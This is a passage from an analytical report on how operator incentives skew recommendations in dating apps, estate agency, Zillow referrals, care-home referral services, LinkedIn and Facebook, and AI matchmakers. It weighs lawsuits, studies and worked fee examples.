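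[R(x, m_x + r) − R(x, m_x)] + [R(y, m_y + r) − R(y, m_y)]

where r is the probability that the two will match, and m_x and m_y are the matches they already have. The first bracket is the gain in x's chance of returning and the second is the gain in y's. Suppose x is equally likely to match with two people, one popular and one with no matches so far. The suggestion would raise the popular person's chance of returning from 90% to 91%, and the other's from 50% to 60%. If x's own gain is the same either way, x sees the second person.

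Choosing the best list in this way takes too much computation on a large site, so MRet scores each candidate separately and sorts by score. The mathematical justification for this shortcut assumes that each additional match adds less to retention than the one before. In a test with 20 users on each side, the shortcut did almost as well as checking every possible list.

In a simulation with 1,000 users on each side, a method that maximised matches retained about as many people as random suggestions did, despite producing far more matches. The MRet method retained more people than either, with about 70% as many matches as the match-maximising method. It also beat a fairness method that gives people exposure in proportion to their expected matches, because some users need more matches than others to stay.

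Kishimoto and colleagues then simulated the Japanese platform, using 1,000 men and 1,000 women who had been relatively active. They estimated the outcome for pairs who had never seen each other and took the return probabilities from 60,000 other records. MRet again retained the most people. Maximising matches came closer to MRet this time, while the fairness method and random suggestions did poorly because matches were rare. MRet was likely to come first because the simulation scored each method with the kind of return curve that MRet is designed to maximise. The researchers did not test MRet on people using the platform.

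The nearest live test, reported in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026), took place on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese recruitment service where recruiters see a ranked list of candidates and message those who interest them. For four weeks in late 2025, about 3,000 recruiters saw a ranking that moved up candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages from recruiters, provided they were reasonably likely to match. A similar number saw the usual ranking.

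Candidates' odds of leaving the service were about 4% lower with the new ranking, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.128). The researchers found no sign that more companies left. The service adds the extra points to a match score because it wants to keep the candidate, so they have the same form as λb in the formula. In this case the operator's interest favoured people whom the old ranking had neglected, which shows that a positive λ can help some users, though it may hurt those who moved down to make room for them.

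### More matches or more lasting relationships

Both studies counted people as losses even when they stopped logging in because they had found what they wanted. Kishimoto and colleagues define retention as a login in the following month, so someone who deleted the app after moving in with a partner looks the same in the data as someone who gave up on dating. An algorithm that maximises this measure will act to prevent both outcomes if it can predict them.

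Suppose an app can suggest one of two people to a subscriber. With the first, there is a 60% chance that both will like each other but only a 2% chance of a lasting relationship. With the second, the chances are 30% and 8%. Ranking by likely matches would put the first person on top, and so would ranking by expected logins next month, if matches bring people back. But a subscriber looking for a lasting relationship would want to meet the second.

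If each subscriber is worth $600 in future payments, the operator loses $1,200 when a couple leave together. By the earlier arithmetic, the expected loss is $24 for the first suggestion and $96 for the second. The most defensible form of the common charge is that an operator can gain from giving a lonely user more matches but still lose from giving her the right one. Referrals and higher prices reduce the loss. So does user frustration, because a subscriber who was about to give up would have paid little more anyway.

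The two people may also be worth different amounts to the operator. Kishimoto and colleagues treat both sides equally, but point out that men are often the ones who pay in online dating and that a platform may care more about keeping them. An operator that reasoned this way would choose women's introductions partly for their effect on whether men keep subscribing.

Dating apps may rank by matches or logins without intending to keep users single, because they can observe these, whereas relationships develop elsewhere. A personal AI agent with access to its user's messages and calendar could often tell whether two people were still seeing each other a year later. Its operator could then optimise for lasting relationships, or avoid them more accurately than a dating app can. Some matchmakers charge a success fee, which changes their incentive considerably.

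### The lawsuit over addictive design

On Valentine's Day 2024, six users sued Match Group in a federal court in San Francisco over Tinder, Hinge and The League, a smaller dating app. They alleged that the company designed the apps to "transform users into gamblers locked in a search for psychological rewards". The alleged methods included unpredictable rewards, notifications that play on the fear of missing out, and a secret algorithm that rewards compulsive use. The users also alleged that Match Group charged people to lift limits it had imposed, such as the cap on daily likes, while advertising Hinge as "designed to be deleted". They sought damages, warnings about addiction and an end to that slogan.

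Some of the support for these claims is weak. The complaint cites a survey in which 90% of singles said they were addicted to dating apps, but the survey came from eHarmony, a competing dating service. Michigan Public's *Maker of Tinder, Hinge sued over 'addictive' dating apps* (2024) provides more telling evidence, reporting that Tinder's co-founder Jonathan Badeen had told a journalist that the swipe was partly inspired by B. F. Skinner's experiments, in which pigeons kept pecking for food that arrived at random intervals. His account is evidence about how Tinder encourages people to keep swiping, but it doesn't show that Tinder withholds suitable partners, since an app could do either without the other.

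Match Group called the lawsuit "ridiculous" and denied that it made its money from advertising or from how long people spend on its apps. A spokesperson quoted by Michigan Public said the company wanted its users to go out on dates and leave the apps. According to the complaint, 98% of the company's revenue comes from users, which is consistent with the denial about advertising. But a subscription also earns more the longer someone stays, so the absence of advertising doesn't remove the conflict.

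In April 2024 Match Group asked the court to send the claims to arbitration, because the users had agreed to it when they opened their accounts. Law360's *Oksayan et al v. MatchGroup, Inc* reports that the company called the allegations "preposterous". The users replied that the arbitration agreement was unconscionable. That December the court granted the company's request and ruled that the users must bring their claims individually, according to Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024). A year later the case was over, according to MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025). The court never decided whether the allegations were true. Arbitration is usually private, so the public may not learn what evidence the two sides had.

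### Evidence that an app holds back good partners

Match Group also argued, according to Top Class Actions, that countless people had started relationships through its apps and then deleted the apps. This is surely true, but an app that gave some weight to retention would still produce many couples. The relevant comparison is with how many it would have produced if it had ranked people solely for the users' benefit.

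Evidence that an app restricts whom its users can meet also would not show whether it gains by keeping them single. *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2021) finds that a platform run only for its users' welfare may also limit their choices, because people who can meet the most popular users may wait for them instead of accepting someone who would suit them well. The proposed design divides users into small, separate markets and still achieves at least a quarter of the greatest possible welfare.

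The case that dating apps have an incentive to keep users single is fairly strong. A subscription business loses revenue when a couple leaves for good, users can't easily tell slow matching from bad luck, and researchers have already built rankings in which a happy departure counts as a failure. The incentive is weaker for users with few matches, because the operator does better by helping them, and it could reverse for an app that gets most of its customers through couples' recommendations.

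There is much less evidence about how the apps behave. The FTC's allegations against Match.com concerned how it sold subscriptions, and the 2024 lawsuit ended before a court examined how any of the apps rank people. Neither establishes that a dating app has held back a good partner to keep someone subscribed. The most useful evidence would be an app operator's own experiments, especially any in which a ranking produced more couples who stayed together and the operator rejected it because subscriptions fell.

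## Estate agents and care-home referral services paid by the other side

Outsiders can only guess how strongly money affects dating apps' rankings, because the apps keep them private. Its effect on home sales in the United States is easier to study because, for many years, each listing recorded what the seller would pay the agent who brought a buyer. Researchers could compare that offer with what happened to the house.

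### How sellers paid the buyer's agent

A buyer's agent finds houses, arranges visits and negotiates for the buyer, but was traditionally paid by the seller. The seller agreed a total commission with a listing agency, which promised part of it to whichever agency found a buyer. On a $500,000 house with a 5% commission, each agency typically received $12,500. A buyer's agent who kept the usual 60% of the agency's share took home $7,500. If the seller offered the buyer's side 2% instead of 2.5%, the agent's pay fell to $6,000.

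The listing database showed agents, but not buyers, the commission offered on each house. An agent who wanted a higher fee could leave a house with a low commission off the day's tour, dwell on its faults or put less effort into negotiating for it.

Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, looked for this behaviour in 653,475 listings from eastern Massachusetts between 1998 and 2011. About 59% of the listings offered the buyer's agent a 2.5% commission and 31% offered 2%. The researchers counted anything below 2.5% as low. Buyers couldn't see the commission offer, so it should not have affected sales if their agents cared only about them. The study therefore tested whether λ was zero in the formula u + λb.

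Low-commission listings were nine percentage points less likely to sell when the researchers allowed only for the local market and the date. The gap narrowed to five points when they compared the same property at different times and also allowed for the seller's patience and the record of the listing agent and office. That is still sizeable, since only about 56% of listings in that comparison sold. The low-commission houses that did sell took about eight days (12%) longer and sold for roughly the same price.

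Listing agents could have caused the same pattern by putting less effort into these houses, since they usually earned the low rate too. Barwick and colleagues therefore compared listings by the same agent in the same year that would earn that agent nearly the same fee. For example, a listing agent earns $10,000 on either a $500,000 house at 2% or a $400,000 house at 2.5%. But the buyer's agent for the $500,000 house could earn $12,500 on a similar one nearby at 2.5%. Among these listings, the gap was again five points.

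Sellers' patience was another possible explanation, since someone holding out for a high price might also refuse to pay a high commission. The gap was seven points when the researchers compared listings by the same seller.

The researchers also used geography to account for differences between houses that they couldn't observe. Offices tended to offer lower commissions if they were near a branch of Century 21, a chain that often did the same, and higher ones if they were near Coldwell Banker, which rarely offered low commissions. Using only the variation in commissions predicted by distance to these chains, they found a gap of eight points. This method fails if being near one of the chains affects sales in some other way, but the estimate is consistent with the others, which rest on different assumptions.

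A low commission did more harm in neighbourhoods where more competing houses offered a high one, as the formula predicts. Large firms were especially unlikely to bring buyers to low-commission houses, perhaps to discourage discounting as well as to earn more on the immediate sale. New brokerages that began with low commissions were less likely to grow into leading firms, so steering may have helped keep commissions high.

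The evidence that agents steered buyers is strong, but Barwick and colleagues measured only the harm to sellers. They did not observe which houses agents showed or whether buyers ended up in homes that suited them less.

### The 2024 settlement

In March 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the main trade body for US estate agents, agreed to pay $418 million and change its rules to settle lawsuits brought by home sellers. Since August 2024, listing databases run under its rules may not show offers of pay to buyers' agents. An agent must also sign a written agreement with a buyer, stating the agent's pay, before they tour a home together. Sellers may still offer to pay the buyer's agent, but must make the offer outside those databases.

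The agreement also caps what the agent can receive from any source, so an agent whose client has agreed to 2.5% gains nothing extra from a seller who offers 3%. If a seller offers only 2% and the buyer makes up the difference, the agent earns the same on every house at a given price and has no reason to steer her by commission. If she can't afford to, the old incentive to steer her elsewhere remains, although she is now more likely to know about it.

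Commissions changed little at first. Redfin, a brokerage, reported that buyers' agents earned an average of about 2.4% in mid-2025, close to the level before the change. That average doesn't show whether agents still steer buyers. Steering is also harder to study under the new rules, because the databases no longer contain the commission offers that Barwick and colleagues used.

### Zillow's referral fees and mortgage targets

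Online platforms now act as another intermediary, introducing buyers to agents. Zillow, a large US property website, shows a "Contact agent" button beside each house. According to the *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by five homebuyers, Zillow passes the details of anyone who clicks it to an agent in its referral programme. Agents in the programme, called Preferred (formerly Flex), pay Zillow 40% of their commission if the buyer completes a purchase. On the $500,000 house above, Zillow would receive $5,000 of the agency's $12,500. An agent who refuses these terms gets no introductions from the programme, however good they are.

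Zillow also owns a mortgage lender, Zillow Home Loans. The homebuyers allege that Zillow sent more clients to agents who steered buyers to this lender and dropped agents who missed their targets. One says her agent claimed the loan would have lower fees because the brokerage and Zillow were part of the same company. Another says he was told he would lose the house if he used a slower lender. If the allegations are true, Zillow rewarded agents with future introductions instead of cash.

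The complaint also relies on a study by the economist Steven Salop, who compared conventional 30-year loans made between 2022 and 2024 and found that Zillow's borrowers paid significantly more. CoStar, which owns a competing property website, helped fund the study. Even if the estimate is right, a higher price doesn't establish steering, since some borrowers may have chosen the most convenient lender. Zillow's own research, as quoted in the complaint, found that almost 70% of buyers apply to only one lender. Such buyers would be easy to steer and would rarely find out if another lender would have charged them less.

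In *Taylor v. Zillow Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed all the claims in the buyers' earlier complaint on 27 July but allowed them to try again. Federal law bans kickbacks for referrals to mortgage lenders and other services needed to complete a home purchase, but only people who paid for the service can sue. Judge James Robart found that the buyers had not claimed to have paid for any of the services at issue, and that by their own account the 40% fee came from the sellers' side. Users who get free advice because someone else pays for it may therefore be unable to sue under this law.

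The judge also held that Zillow's terms of use and other notices disclosed the arrangement, so buyers "had notice of the challenged conduct and the means to avoid it". Under the terms he quoted, Zillow may receive "valuable consideration" for connecting buyers with agents. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) models this kind of partial disclosure, in which clients know that a broker earns commissions but not how much each product pays. A buyer who knows only that fees exist can't tell which suggestions to distrust, because that depends on how the fees differ.

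A Zillow spokesperson, quoted in Real Estate News' *Judge dismisses case alleging Zillow violated RESPA, RICO laws* (2026), called the claims "completely baseless" and said buyers choose whether and how to use its tools. The buyers filed their narrower complaint on 17 August, listing what each paid Zillow's lender directly, including a $1,500 origination fee in four of the five cases. If they win on the kickback claim, the law entitles them to three times those charges.

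Estate agents have had more success so far. Stephanie Dupuis, an agent in Washington State, sued Zillow in January 2026 on behalf of agents in its programmes. According to Mortgage Professional's *Supreme Court won't rescue Zillow from iBuying investor suit* (2026), she alleges that Zillow graded agents on how many buyers they got preapproved by its lender, and that those with low scores received fewer referrals or lost their place in the programme. On 28 September Judge Robart let her antitrust case proceed, finding that the agents had adequately alleged they had "no choice" if they wanted referrals (Law360's *Zillow Must Face Realtors' Antitrust Suit Over Referral Terms*). Zillow responded that consumers control which agent and lender they use and that its referral fees are normal for the industry, according to RISMedia. It has since asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that he relied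 on cases that don't apply (Law360's *Zillow Says Court Misread Case Law In Realtors' Antitrust Suit*). Neither ruling decided whether Zillow's agents steered anyone.

### Free advice about care homes

Families often look for a care home in a hurry, after a fall or a diagnosis, and few have done it before. A Place for Mom, the largest US referral service of this kind, gives them an adviser and a list of homes at no charge. A home pays the company when someone the company referred moves in. Senator Robert Casey (2024), then chair of the Senate's committee on ageing, described this arrangement in a letter to the company's chief executive. The advisers recommended only homes in the company's network, which had about 14,000 of the roughly 30,600 in the country.

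The company told homes that its fee covered the first month's rent and care, so it earns more from an expensive home than a cheap one. The median rent was $5,350 a month, but some homes charged more than $16,000. Casey also quoted the company's own figures, which put the share of families who paid above the top of their stated budget for assisted living at 38%, by an average of $987 a month. If the fee equals the first month's bill, the company gains that $987 once, while the family pays almost $12,000 more every year. Casey called this upselling. The figures don't prove it, because families who have never bought care may well set their first budget too low, but the company had no financial reason to keep them within that budget.

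The company also excluded families who relied on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, although Medicaid helps pay for the care of almost a fifth of assisted-living residents. In its guidance for homes, the company wrote that advisers "do their best to ensure that no federally funded family is referred".

In May 2024 The Washington Post compared the company's recommendations with state inspection records. More than a third of the company's most highly recommended homes in 28 states had received citations for neglect or substandard care in the previous two years, according to Kentucky Health News' *Nursing-home referral service does not inform users about violations*. The company didn't tell families about the citations and didn't check the homes' records independently.

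This is good evidence that a recommendation was a poor guide to safety. It is weaker evidence of steering, because it doesn't show how often inspectors cited homes outside the network. If that rate was also a third, the recommendations were no worse than a random choice. The company still had a reason not to look closely, since it would have lost a cited home's fees by removing that home from the list.

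A Place for Mom described its recommendations as unbiased. JCA's *Senior Care Referral Site Omits Neglect Findings* quotes its website as saying that advisers' pay doesn't vary between communities in its network. That would remove an adviser's personal reason to prefer one paying home to another, but the company still earns more from some homes than from others and nothing from those outside the network. ASHA (2024), a senior-housing trade association, wrote to the Post that its reporting was one-sided and focused on a very small number of tragedies in an industry that serves more than a million people a year.

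Casey asked the company to list the 100 homes that had paid it the most over three years and the 100 to which it had referred the most people. The two lists would overlap even without steering, because a home that receives many referrals also pays many fees. A better test would compare how often advisers suggested similar homes that paid different fees, much as Barwick and colleagues did with houses.

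### When non-payers are missing from the list

A referral service that leaves out non-payers can truthfully claim to rank every home on its list by suitability alone and still never suggest the best one. With 14,000 of 30,600 homes in the network, the best home for a family would be missing about 54% of the time if payment had nothing to do with suitability. How much this matters depends on how many alternatives there are. Suppose the value of a home to a family is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The best of n homes is then worth, on average,

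10n / (n + 1)

In a city with 20 possible homes, the best is worth about 9.5 on average. If only nine of them pay, the best on the list is worth 9.0, so the family loses little. In a rural county with two homes, one of which pays, the average value of the best option falls from 6.7 to 5.0. Introductions between people will often be closer to the rural case, because someone may have only two or three neighbours who climb, speak Spanish and are free on Tuesdays.

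Whether a home pays for referrals is probably related to its quality. A home with a long waiting list has little reason to pay a month's income for another resident, but one with empty rooms does. A referral service's list may therefore include too many homes that people who know the area avoid. Some of the homes left off the list would not have helped, though, because they have no vacancy for a family that needs a room this week.

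A referral service has reason to exclude homes that don't pay, since it could not survive if homes received referrals for free. Its advice is valuable to families who would otherwise have searched alone, though they may pay for it indirectly, because homes can recover the referral fees through what they charge residents. The exclusion does most harm when families mistake the service's list for the whole market, and advertising the recommendations as unbiased encourages that mistake.

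### How far this carries over to an AI agent

An AI agent could reproduce each part of this arrangement. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that when a shopping agent favours a more expensive seller, the user may still pay less than the most she was willing to pay, so the agent appears helpful. Someone who asked an agent for a mortgage adviser, a recruiter or a therapist could likewise be steered to a more expensive one and still think the agent had helped, since these professionals can afford to pay for referrals.

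The size of the effect in Massachusetts can't be carried over to AI assistants. Buyers there visited houses in person and could find others on their own, which limited how far their agents could steer them. A user who receives one name from an assistant has less to compare it with. The Massachusetts data also covered more than 35,000 estate agents, some of whom presumably ignored the commission. An operator's choice of λ can apply to every user at once, in which case no user would get a more scrupulous agent by chance. The bias would also be easier to correct, since the operator could change a single setting, while estate agents would each have to change their habits.

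An AI agent with no contract with any home could also search the online inspection reports that the Post used, add the homes that don't pay to a paid list, and point out the citations. Finding people would be harder, because states keep registers of care homes but nobody keeps one of neighbours who would like to practise Spanish. An agent looking for such neighbours depends much more on whichever network its operator has built or bought access to.

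## LinkedIn and Facebook: recommending contacts and groups to millions

LinkedIn and Facebook have for years recommended people and communities to their users, drawing on far larger networks than any matchmaker has. LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional networking site, suggests contacts, and Facebook suggests groups, which are forums for people with a shared interest. The possible conflict of interest comes from how the companies measured a good recommendation, for example by accepted invitations or time spent on the site, rather than from fees paid by the people or groups they recommended.

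### Influence and self-interested influence

A recommender can change whom people meet without serving its operator's interests. Suppose 1,000 newcomers to a city use an app that suggests climbing groups. Without any suggestion, 10 would join a commercial gym's group. If the app ranked groups only by their value to users, 60 would join. The app's actual ranking also counts the operator's benefit, and 75 join. The app therefore adds 65 members, but only 15 of those are due to the operator's self-interest.

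Comparing the app's users with non-users would reveal the 65 but not the 15. Finding the 15 requires comparing two rankings. Even then, the 15 may be no worse off, since some of them may like the gym's group better than the one they would otherwise have joined. The evidence about LinkedIn and Facebook therefore has to show three separate things: whether recommendations changed whom people met, whether the company's own measure determined the direction of the change, and whether users were worse off as a result.

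### How LinkedIn's suggestions affected jobs

LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature suggests people whom members might want to add as contacts. Its algorithm combines three predictions: how likely the member is to send an invitation, how likely the other person is to accept, and how much the two will interact afterwards. LinkedIn chooses how much weight each prediction gets. None of the three predictions measures whether the contact will help either person find work.

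LinkedIn randomly assigned more than 4 million members in 2015 and more than 16 million in 2019 to different versions of this algorithm. Some versions led members to add more weak ties (people with whom they had few connections in common), and others led them to add fewer. During the 2019 tests, members made about 2 billion new connections and submitted more than 70 million job applications, which led to 600,000 new jobs.

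Researchers from LinkedIn, Harvard, Stanford and MIT later used the tests to examine an old theory in sociology, which holds that people find jobs through acquaintances more than through close friends. They published the results in the journal *Science* in 2022. They measured the strength of a tie between two members as

M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

where M is the number of connections they share and D₁ and D₂ are the numbers each has in total. Two members with 200 and 312 connections, ten of them shared, have a tie strength of 10/500, or 0.02. If they shared 50, it would be about 0.11. The researchers also measured strength by how often two people exchanged messages.

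The researchers counted a job move when a member joined a company at least a year after a contact had reported working there, provided the two had been connected for at least a year. A simple comparison suggested that strong ties led to more moves, as earlier large studies had found, but such comparisons can mislead because people who differ in effort or sociability also build different networks. The result reversed when they used only the differences in new ties caused by the random assignment. The chance of a job move rose with the number of shared connections up to about ten and then fell. By the other measure, contacts who rarely exchanged messages were the most useful.

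Members who received more suggestions of moderately weak ties were twice as likely to get jobs at those contacts' companies as members who received more suggestions of strong ties, according to the NZ Herald. But the absolute difference was small, because a new connection of any strength led to a job move well under 1% of the time, and no member could have noticed it from their own experience.

The analysis of job moves used only the 2015 tests, so the best-known figures don't describe its sample, and 98.8% of its data came from the United States. The 2019 tests were too recent for the researchers to follow later moves, so they used them to study job applications. Weak ties led to more applications in industries that rely heavily on software, while strong ties did so in industries that rely on it less. A move to a contact's company doesn't prove that the contact helped. It also doesn't show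 that more people found work overall, since a vacancy that one member fills is closed to everyone else. Two of the five researchers were current or former LinkedIn employees with a significant financial interest in Microsoft.

Despite these limits, the random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence of influence. By adjusting a list of suggested contacts, LinkedIn changed where some people worked. The algorithm ranked people by predicted invitations, acceptances and interaction, so LinkedIn's own measures clearly shaped the list too. It is unclear whether this hurt members, because LinkedIn didn't compare its usual ranking with one designed to help people find jobs. The company applied the findings to other features, including one that tells members when a connection is hiring, but the NZ Herald reports that it made no changes to "People You May Know" because of the study. LinkedIn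 may have left a profitable shortcoming in place, or it may equally have left the feature alone because many members use it to find colleagues they already know.

### Members who did not know about the tests

The New York Times reported in *LinkedIn ran social experiments on over 20 million users for 5 years* (2022) that LinkedIn didn't tell members the tests were under way. Michael Zimmer, director of a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, told the newspaper that some users appeared to have had better access to job opportunities than others.

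LinkedIn replied that it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy, and had answered research questions "without any experimentation on members". Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn scientist who co-wrote the study, said that "no one was put at a disadvantage to find a job". According to iCrewPlay, he later told Ars Technica that the tests were meant to make suggestions more relevant, not to study employment. On this account, the researchers only analysed data that ordinary product testing had already produced.

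The distinction matters for judging the researchers' intentions but makes little difference to a member whose list of contacts LinkedIn had altered at random. Rajkumar's claim about disadvantage is also hard to reconcile with his own results, unless he meant that nobody knew beforehand which version would help. That would be a reasonable defence of running the tests but not of keeping quiet about them, because LinkedIn could have told members it was testing suggestions without revealing which version each of them saw.

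Sinan Aral of MIT, another co-author, defended the experiments as a way to find a better algorithm and give it to everyone. This defence would be stronger if LinkedIn had changed the feature it tested. In *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman objects that members who dislike the terms can only close their accounts. Closing an account may harm a job seeker more than the experiment did.

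### Extremist groups on Facebook

In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. According to her internal presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly the features "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) made the presentation public in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal article. Other employees told them that the problem was not unique to Germany or to groups.

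The 64% is the share of joins to extremist groups that came through Facebook's recommendations. People often misread it as the share of recommendations that were extremist, or the share of users who joined such a group. The figure may also overstate the tools' effect. Out of 1,000 joins, 640 would have come through recommendations, but if half of those people would have found the group anyway, the tools added only 320.

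The newspaper's account also leaves out a comparison needed to interpret the figure. If recommendations produced 64% of joins to gardening groups as well, the algorithm was helping every kind of group to grow and didn't particularly favour extremist ones. If they produced only 30%, something about extremist groups made the algorithm promote them more. Either way, Lee's finding is good evidence that Facebook introduced many people to extremist communities, though it doesn't explain why the algorithm recommended those communities.

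### Why groups mattered to the company

Facebook had commercial reasons to want people in groups. For years its main measure of success was engagement, which included time spent, likes, shares and comments. In January 2018 it changed its main feed to show more posts from friends, family and users' own groups, according to a Facebook memo. In 2019 it redesigned the whole app around groups, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the new "heart of the app". *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued ‘Groups,’ Now Plans Overhaul* (Horwitz, 2021) describes how this also made groups central to the recommendation systems.

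Recommending groups by engagement can favour hostile ones even if nobody intends it. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave a hypothetical example in an interview with the January 6th Committee, which investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In her example, one group expels members for hate speech and another tolerates it. Inflammatory posts provoke replies, so the second group gets more engagement and Facebook recommends it more often.

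Internal documents show that staff expected a conflict between engagement and better recommendations. In 2018 a Facebook team called Common Ground considered suggesting a wider range of groups than people would normally see. It had noticed that hobby groups often brought together people from different backgrounds. The team warned that its proposals might reduce engagement and described some of them as "antigrowth". It later disbanded. When other employees proposed restrictions on political groups in 2020, managers asked how these would affect growth, according to Horwitz.

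Facebook disputed this account. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he had wanted more rigour in how the company vetted changes. Rosen (2020), the executive responsible for safety, wrote in *Investments to Fight Polarization* that the newspaper had relied on a couple of rejected projects and ignored many others. He said Facebook had restricted which groups it recommended and had sometimes accepted lower revenue to reduce divisive content. He didn't address the German figure. *Facebook, Twitter, YouTube are pressed on ‘poisonous’ algorithms* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reported that another executive, Monika Bickert, told a Senate hearing that year that pushing people towards extremist content was not in the company's financial interest.

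Some evidence supports these denials. In written answers to senators, Meta (2023), Facebook's parent company, said that the 2018 change to the feed had cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. A company that cared only about time would have reversed the change. But when Senator Chris Coons asked what measures it used to judge its product teams, Meta called the process "holistic" and listed broad goals such as safety and engagement.

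Bickert could also be right about the company's long-term interest even if an algorithm trained on engagement recommended groups that damaged it. In the formula u + λb, b is whatever number the company supplies to represent its own interest. If that number counts comments but not lost advertisers or public anger, the ranking will rely partly on a poor estimate of that interest, which will harm both the company and its users.

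There is therefore fairly good evidence that growth influenced Facebook's decisions about groups, but weaker evidence that engagement caused the algorithm to recommend extremist groups over others. To establish that, Facebook would have had to recommend groups to a random set of users without taking engagement into account, then compare the groups they joined with those other users joined.

### What Facebook changed

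In August 2020 Facebook's data scientists reviewed the 100 most active US groups about politics and related issues. They judged about 70% unfit to recommend because of problems such as hate speech, misinformation and harassment. Before that year's presidential election, Facebook temporarily stopped recommending such groups and limited how many invitations a member could send each day.

Facebook did not completely stop recommending political groups. The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) tracked what Facebook recommended to a panel of more than 1,900 users. In December 2020, 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most often to the panel were political. Without the panel, outsiders would have had to rely on Facebook's statement that it had stopped.

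After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Facebook made the restriction permanent and extended it to health groups. It also decided not to promote any new group for the group's first 21 days. Meta told the senators that it had since applied the rule on political groups worldwide.

These changes addressed only one way groups grow. According to Horwitz, "Stop the Steal", a group that organised protests against the election result, gained 361,000 members in less than 24 hours without any promotion by Facebook's algorithms. People can recruit one another very quickly, although the operator also influences this by deciding how many strangers a member may invite.

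### Who was worse off

It is harder to say whether Facebook's recommendations harmed the people who followed them. Someone who joins an extremist group may enjoy it and stay for years, so neither engagement nor the member's opinion would reveal a loss. Harm to other people is easier to see. Facebook's researchers found that one group with 58,000 members had enthusiastic calls for violence every day. The formula's u leaves out the people such a group threatens.

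Facebook's *Extremism Is Bad for Our Business* (2021) argues that research doesn't support blaming the company for political polarisation, which began to rise in some countries before Facebook existed and has fallen in others while its use grew. This is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that its tools led people to extremist groups. Just Security (2023) concludes that poor and inconsistent moderation contributed more to the Capitol attack than recommendation algorithms did, though it doesn't dismiss the algorithms' role.

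An AI agent could read a group's posts before recommending it and warn the user about hostility. But most of the groups in Facebook's 2020 review were private, so only members could read the posts. An independent agent would have had to judge these groups by their names and descriptions. Facebook could read the posts, but it also stood to gain from the groups' growth.

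## AI matchmakers and networkers, and how they are paid

LinkedIn and Facebook suggest many people and groups, and their users choose among them. A newer kind of service interviews each user, picks one person for her and arranges the meeting. Some of these services charge for each introduction, so it is easier to tell which introductions they have a financial incentive to favor.

### From interview to first date

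Known, an AI matchmaker in San Francisco, has no swiping and no chat between users. The South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes how one user, Marie Lansley, spent about 15 minutes telling an AI voice about her upbringing, her education, her past relationships and whether she wanted a serious one. Weeks later she received a match and a written summary of why the two might be compatible. He wasn't her type, and she was not keen to pay the $15 it would cost to meet him.

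Amata sells a $20 "date token" to users who agree to a match, then plans the date. If both people pay, its 2,000 first dates a month bring in about $80,000 monthly. Amata temporarily stops matching anyone who cancels two dates in a row. Paying in advance also makes people more likely to turn up, as Axios notes about Known's fee. Another service, Joey, interviews people by phone, then verifies them and connects them by text. Its founder, Carly Malatskey, expects users to keep asking it for advice as they date, which would give Joey something to offer even after a good match.

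Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, and Bumble's chief executive, Whitney Wolfe Herd, have announced AI matchmaking services but given few details. McLeod planned to launch Overtone, a voice-based matchmaker, in late 2026. SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026) reports that Overtone raised $18 million from investors including Match Group, which owns Hinge. Match Group will therefore gain as a shareholder if Overtone does well, but lose if Overtone's customers cancel their Hinge subscriptions. While still running Hinge, McLeod told Nolan (2025), in *Hinge’s CEO says dating isn’t something people should leave up to AI*, that social media had done harm by optimising for "engagement and retention and not belonging and connection". Wolfe Herd told Axios that Bumble's assistant, Bee, would arrive later in 2026. Because Bee will be part of a subscription app, it will start with that app's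 incentives.

### What each kind of fee rewards

Suppose a matchmaker can introduce a user to one of two people. With candidate X there is an 80% chance of a first date and a 5% chance of a lasting relationship. With candidate Y the chances are 50% and 15%. A user who wants a lasting relationship should meet Y.

If she pays $20 for each date, the matchmaker earns an average of $16 by suggesting X and $10 by suggesting Y, so it does better by suggesting X. If she instead pays $5,000 once a relationship has lasted, the averages are $250 for X and $750 for Y. A subscription service, like a dating app, loses her future payments if she finds a partner. If those payments are worth $600, suggesting X costs the service $30 on average and suggesting Y costs it $90.

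An operator that introduces founders to investors, unlike one that arranges marriages, can own part of what it helps create. Suppose the user is a founder, X and Y are investors, and the percentages are the chances of a first meeting and of an investment. If an investment raises the value of her company by $500,000, an operator that owns 1% of it gains $5,000.

| How the operator earns | Expected gain from X | Expected gain from Y | Better for the operator |
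|---|---|---|---|
| $20 for each first date | $16 | $10 | X |
| $5,000 for a lasting relationship | $250 | $750 | Y |
| Subscription worth $600 if she stays | −$30 | −$90 | X |
| 1% of the user's company | $250 | $750 | Y |

The equity result depends on whose shares the operator holds. If its stake in investor X's firm would gain $20,000 from a deal, introducing her to X is worth an expected $1,000 to the operator, so it earns more by sending her to X, even though X is less likely to back her than the other investor.

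The date fee looks worse over time than it does for a single introduction. With candidates like X, a user would need 20 introductions on average to find a lasting relationship, and would go on 16 dates and pay $320. With candidates like Y, she would need fewer than seven introductions and pay about $67. Most people would give up well before their sixteenth date, which limits what the matchmaker can earn this way. The date fee does have an advantage over a subscription, because the matchmaker earns nothing from a user who meets nobody.

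A matchmaker could combine the two fees. With a date fee of d and a success fee of S, Y earns it more than X if

0.5d + 0.15S > 0.8d + 0.05S

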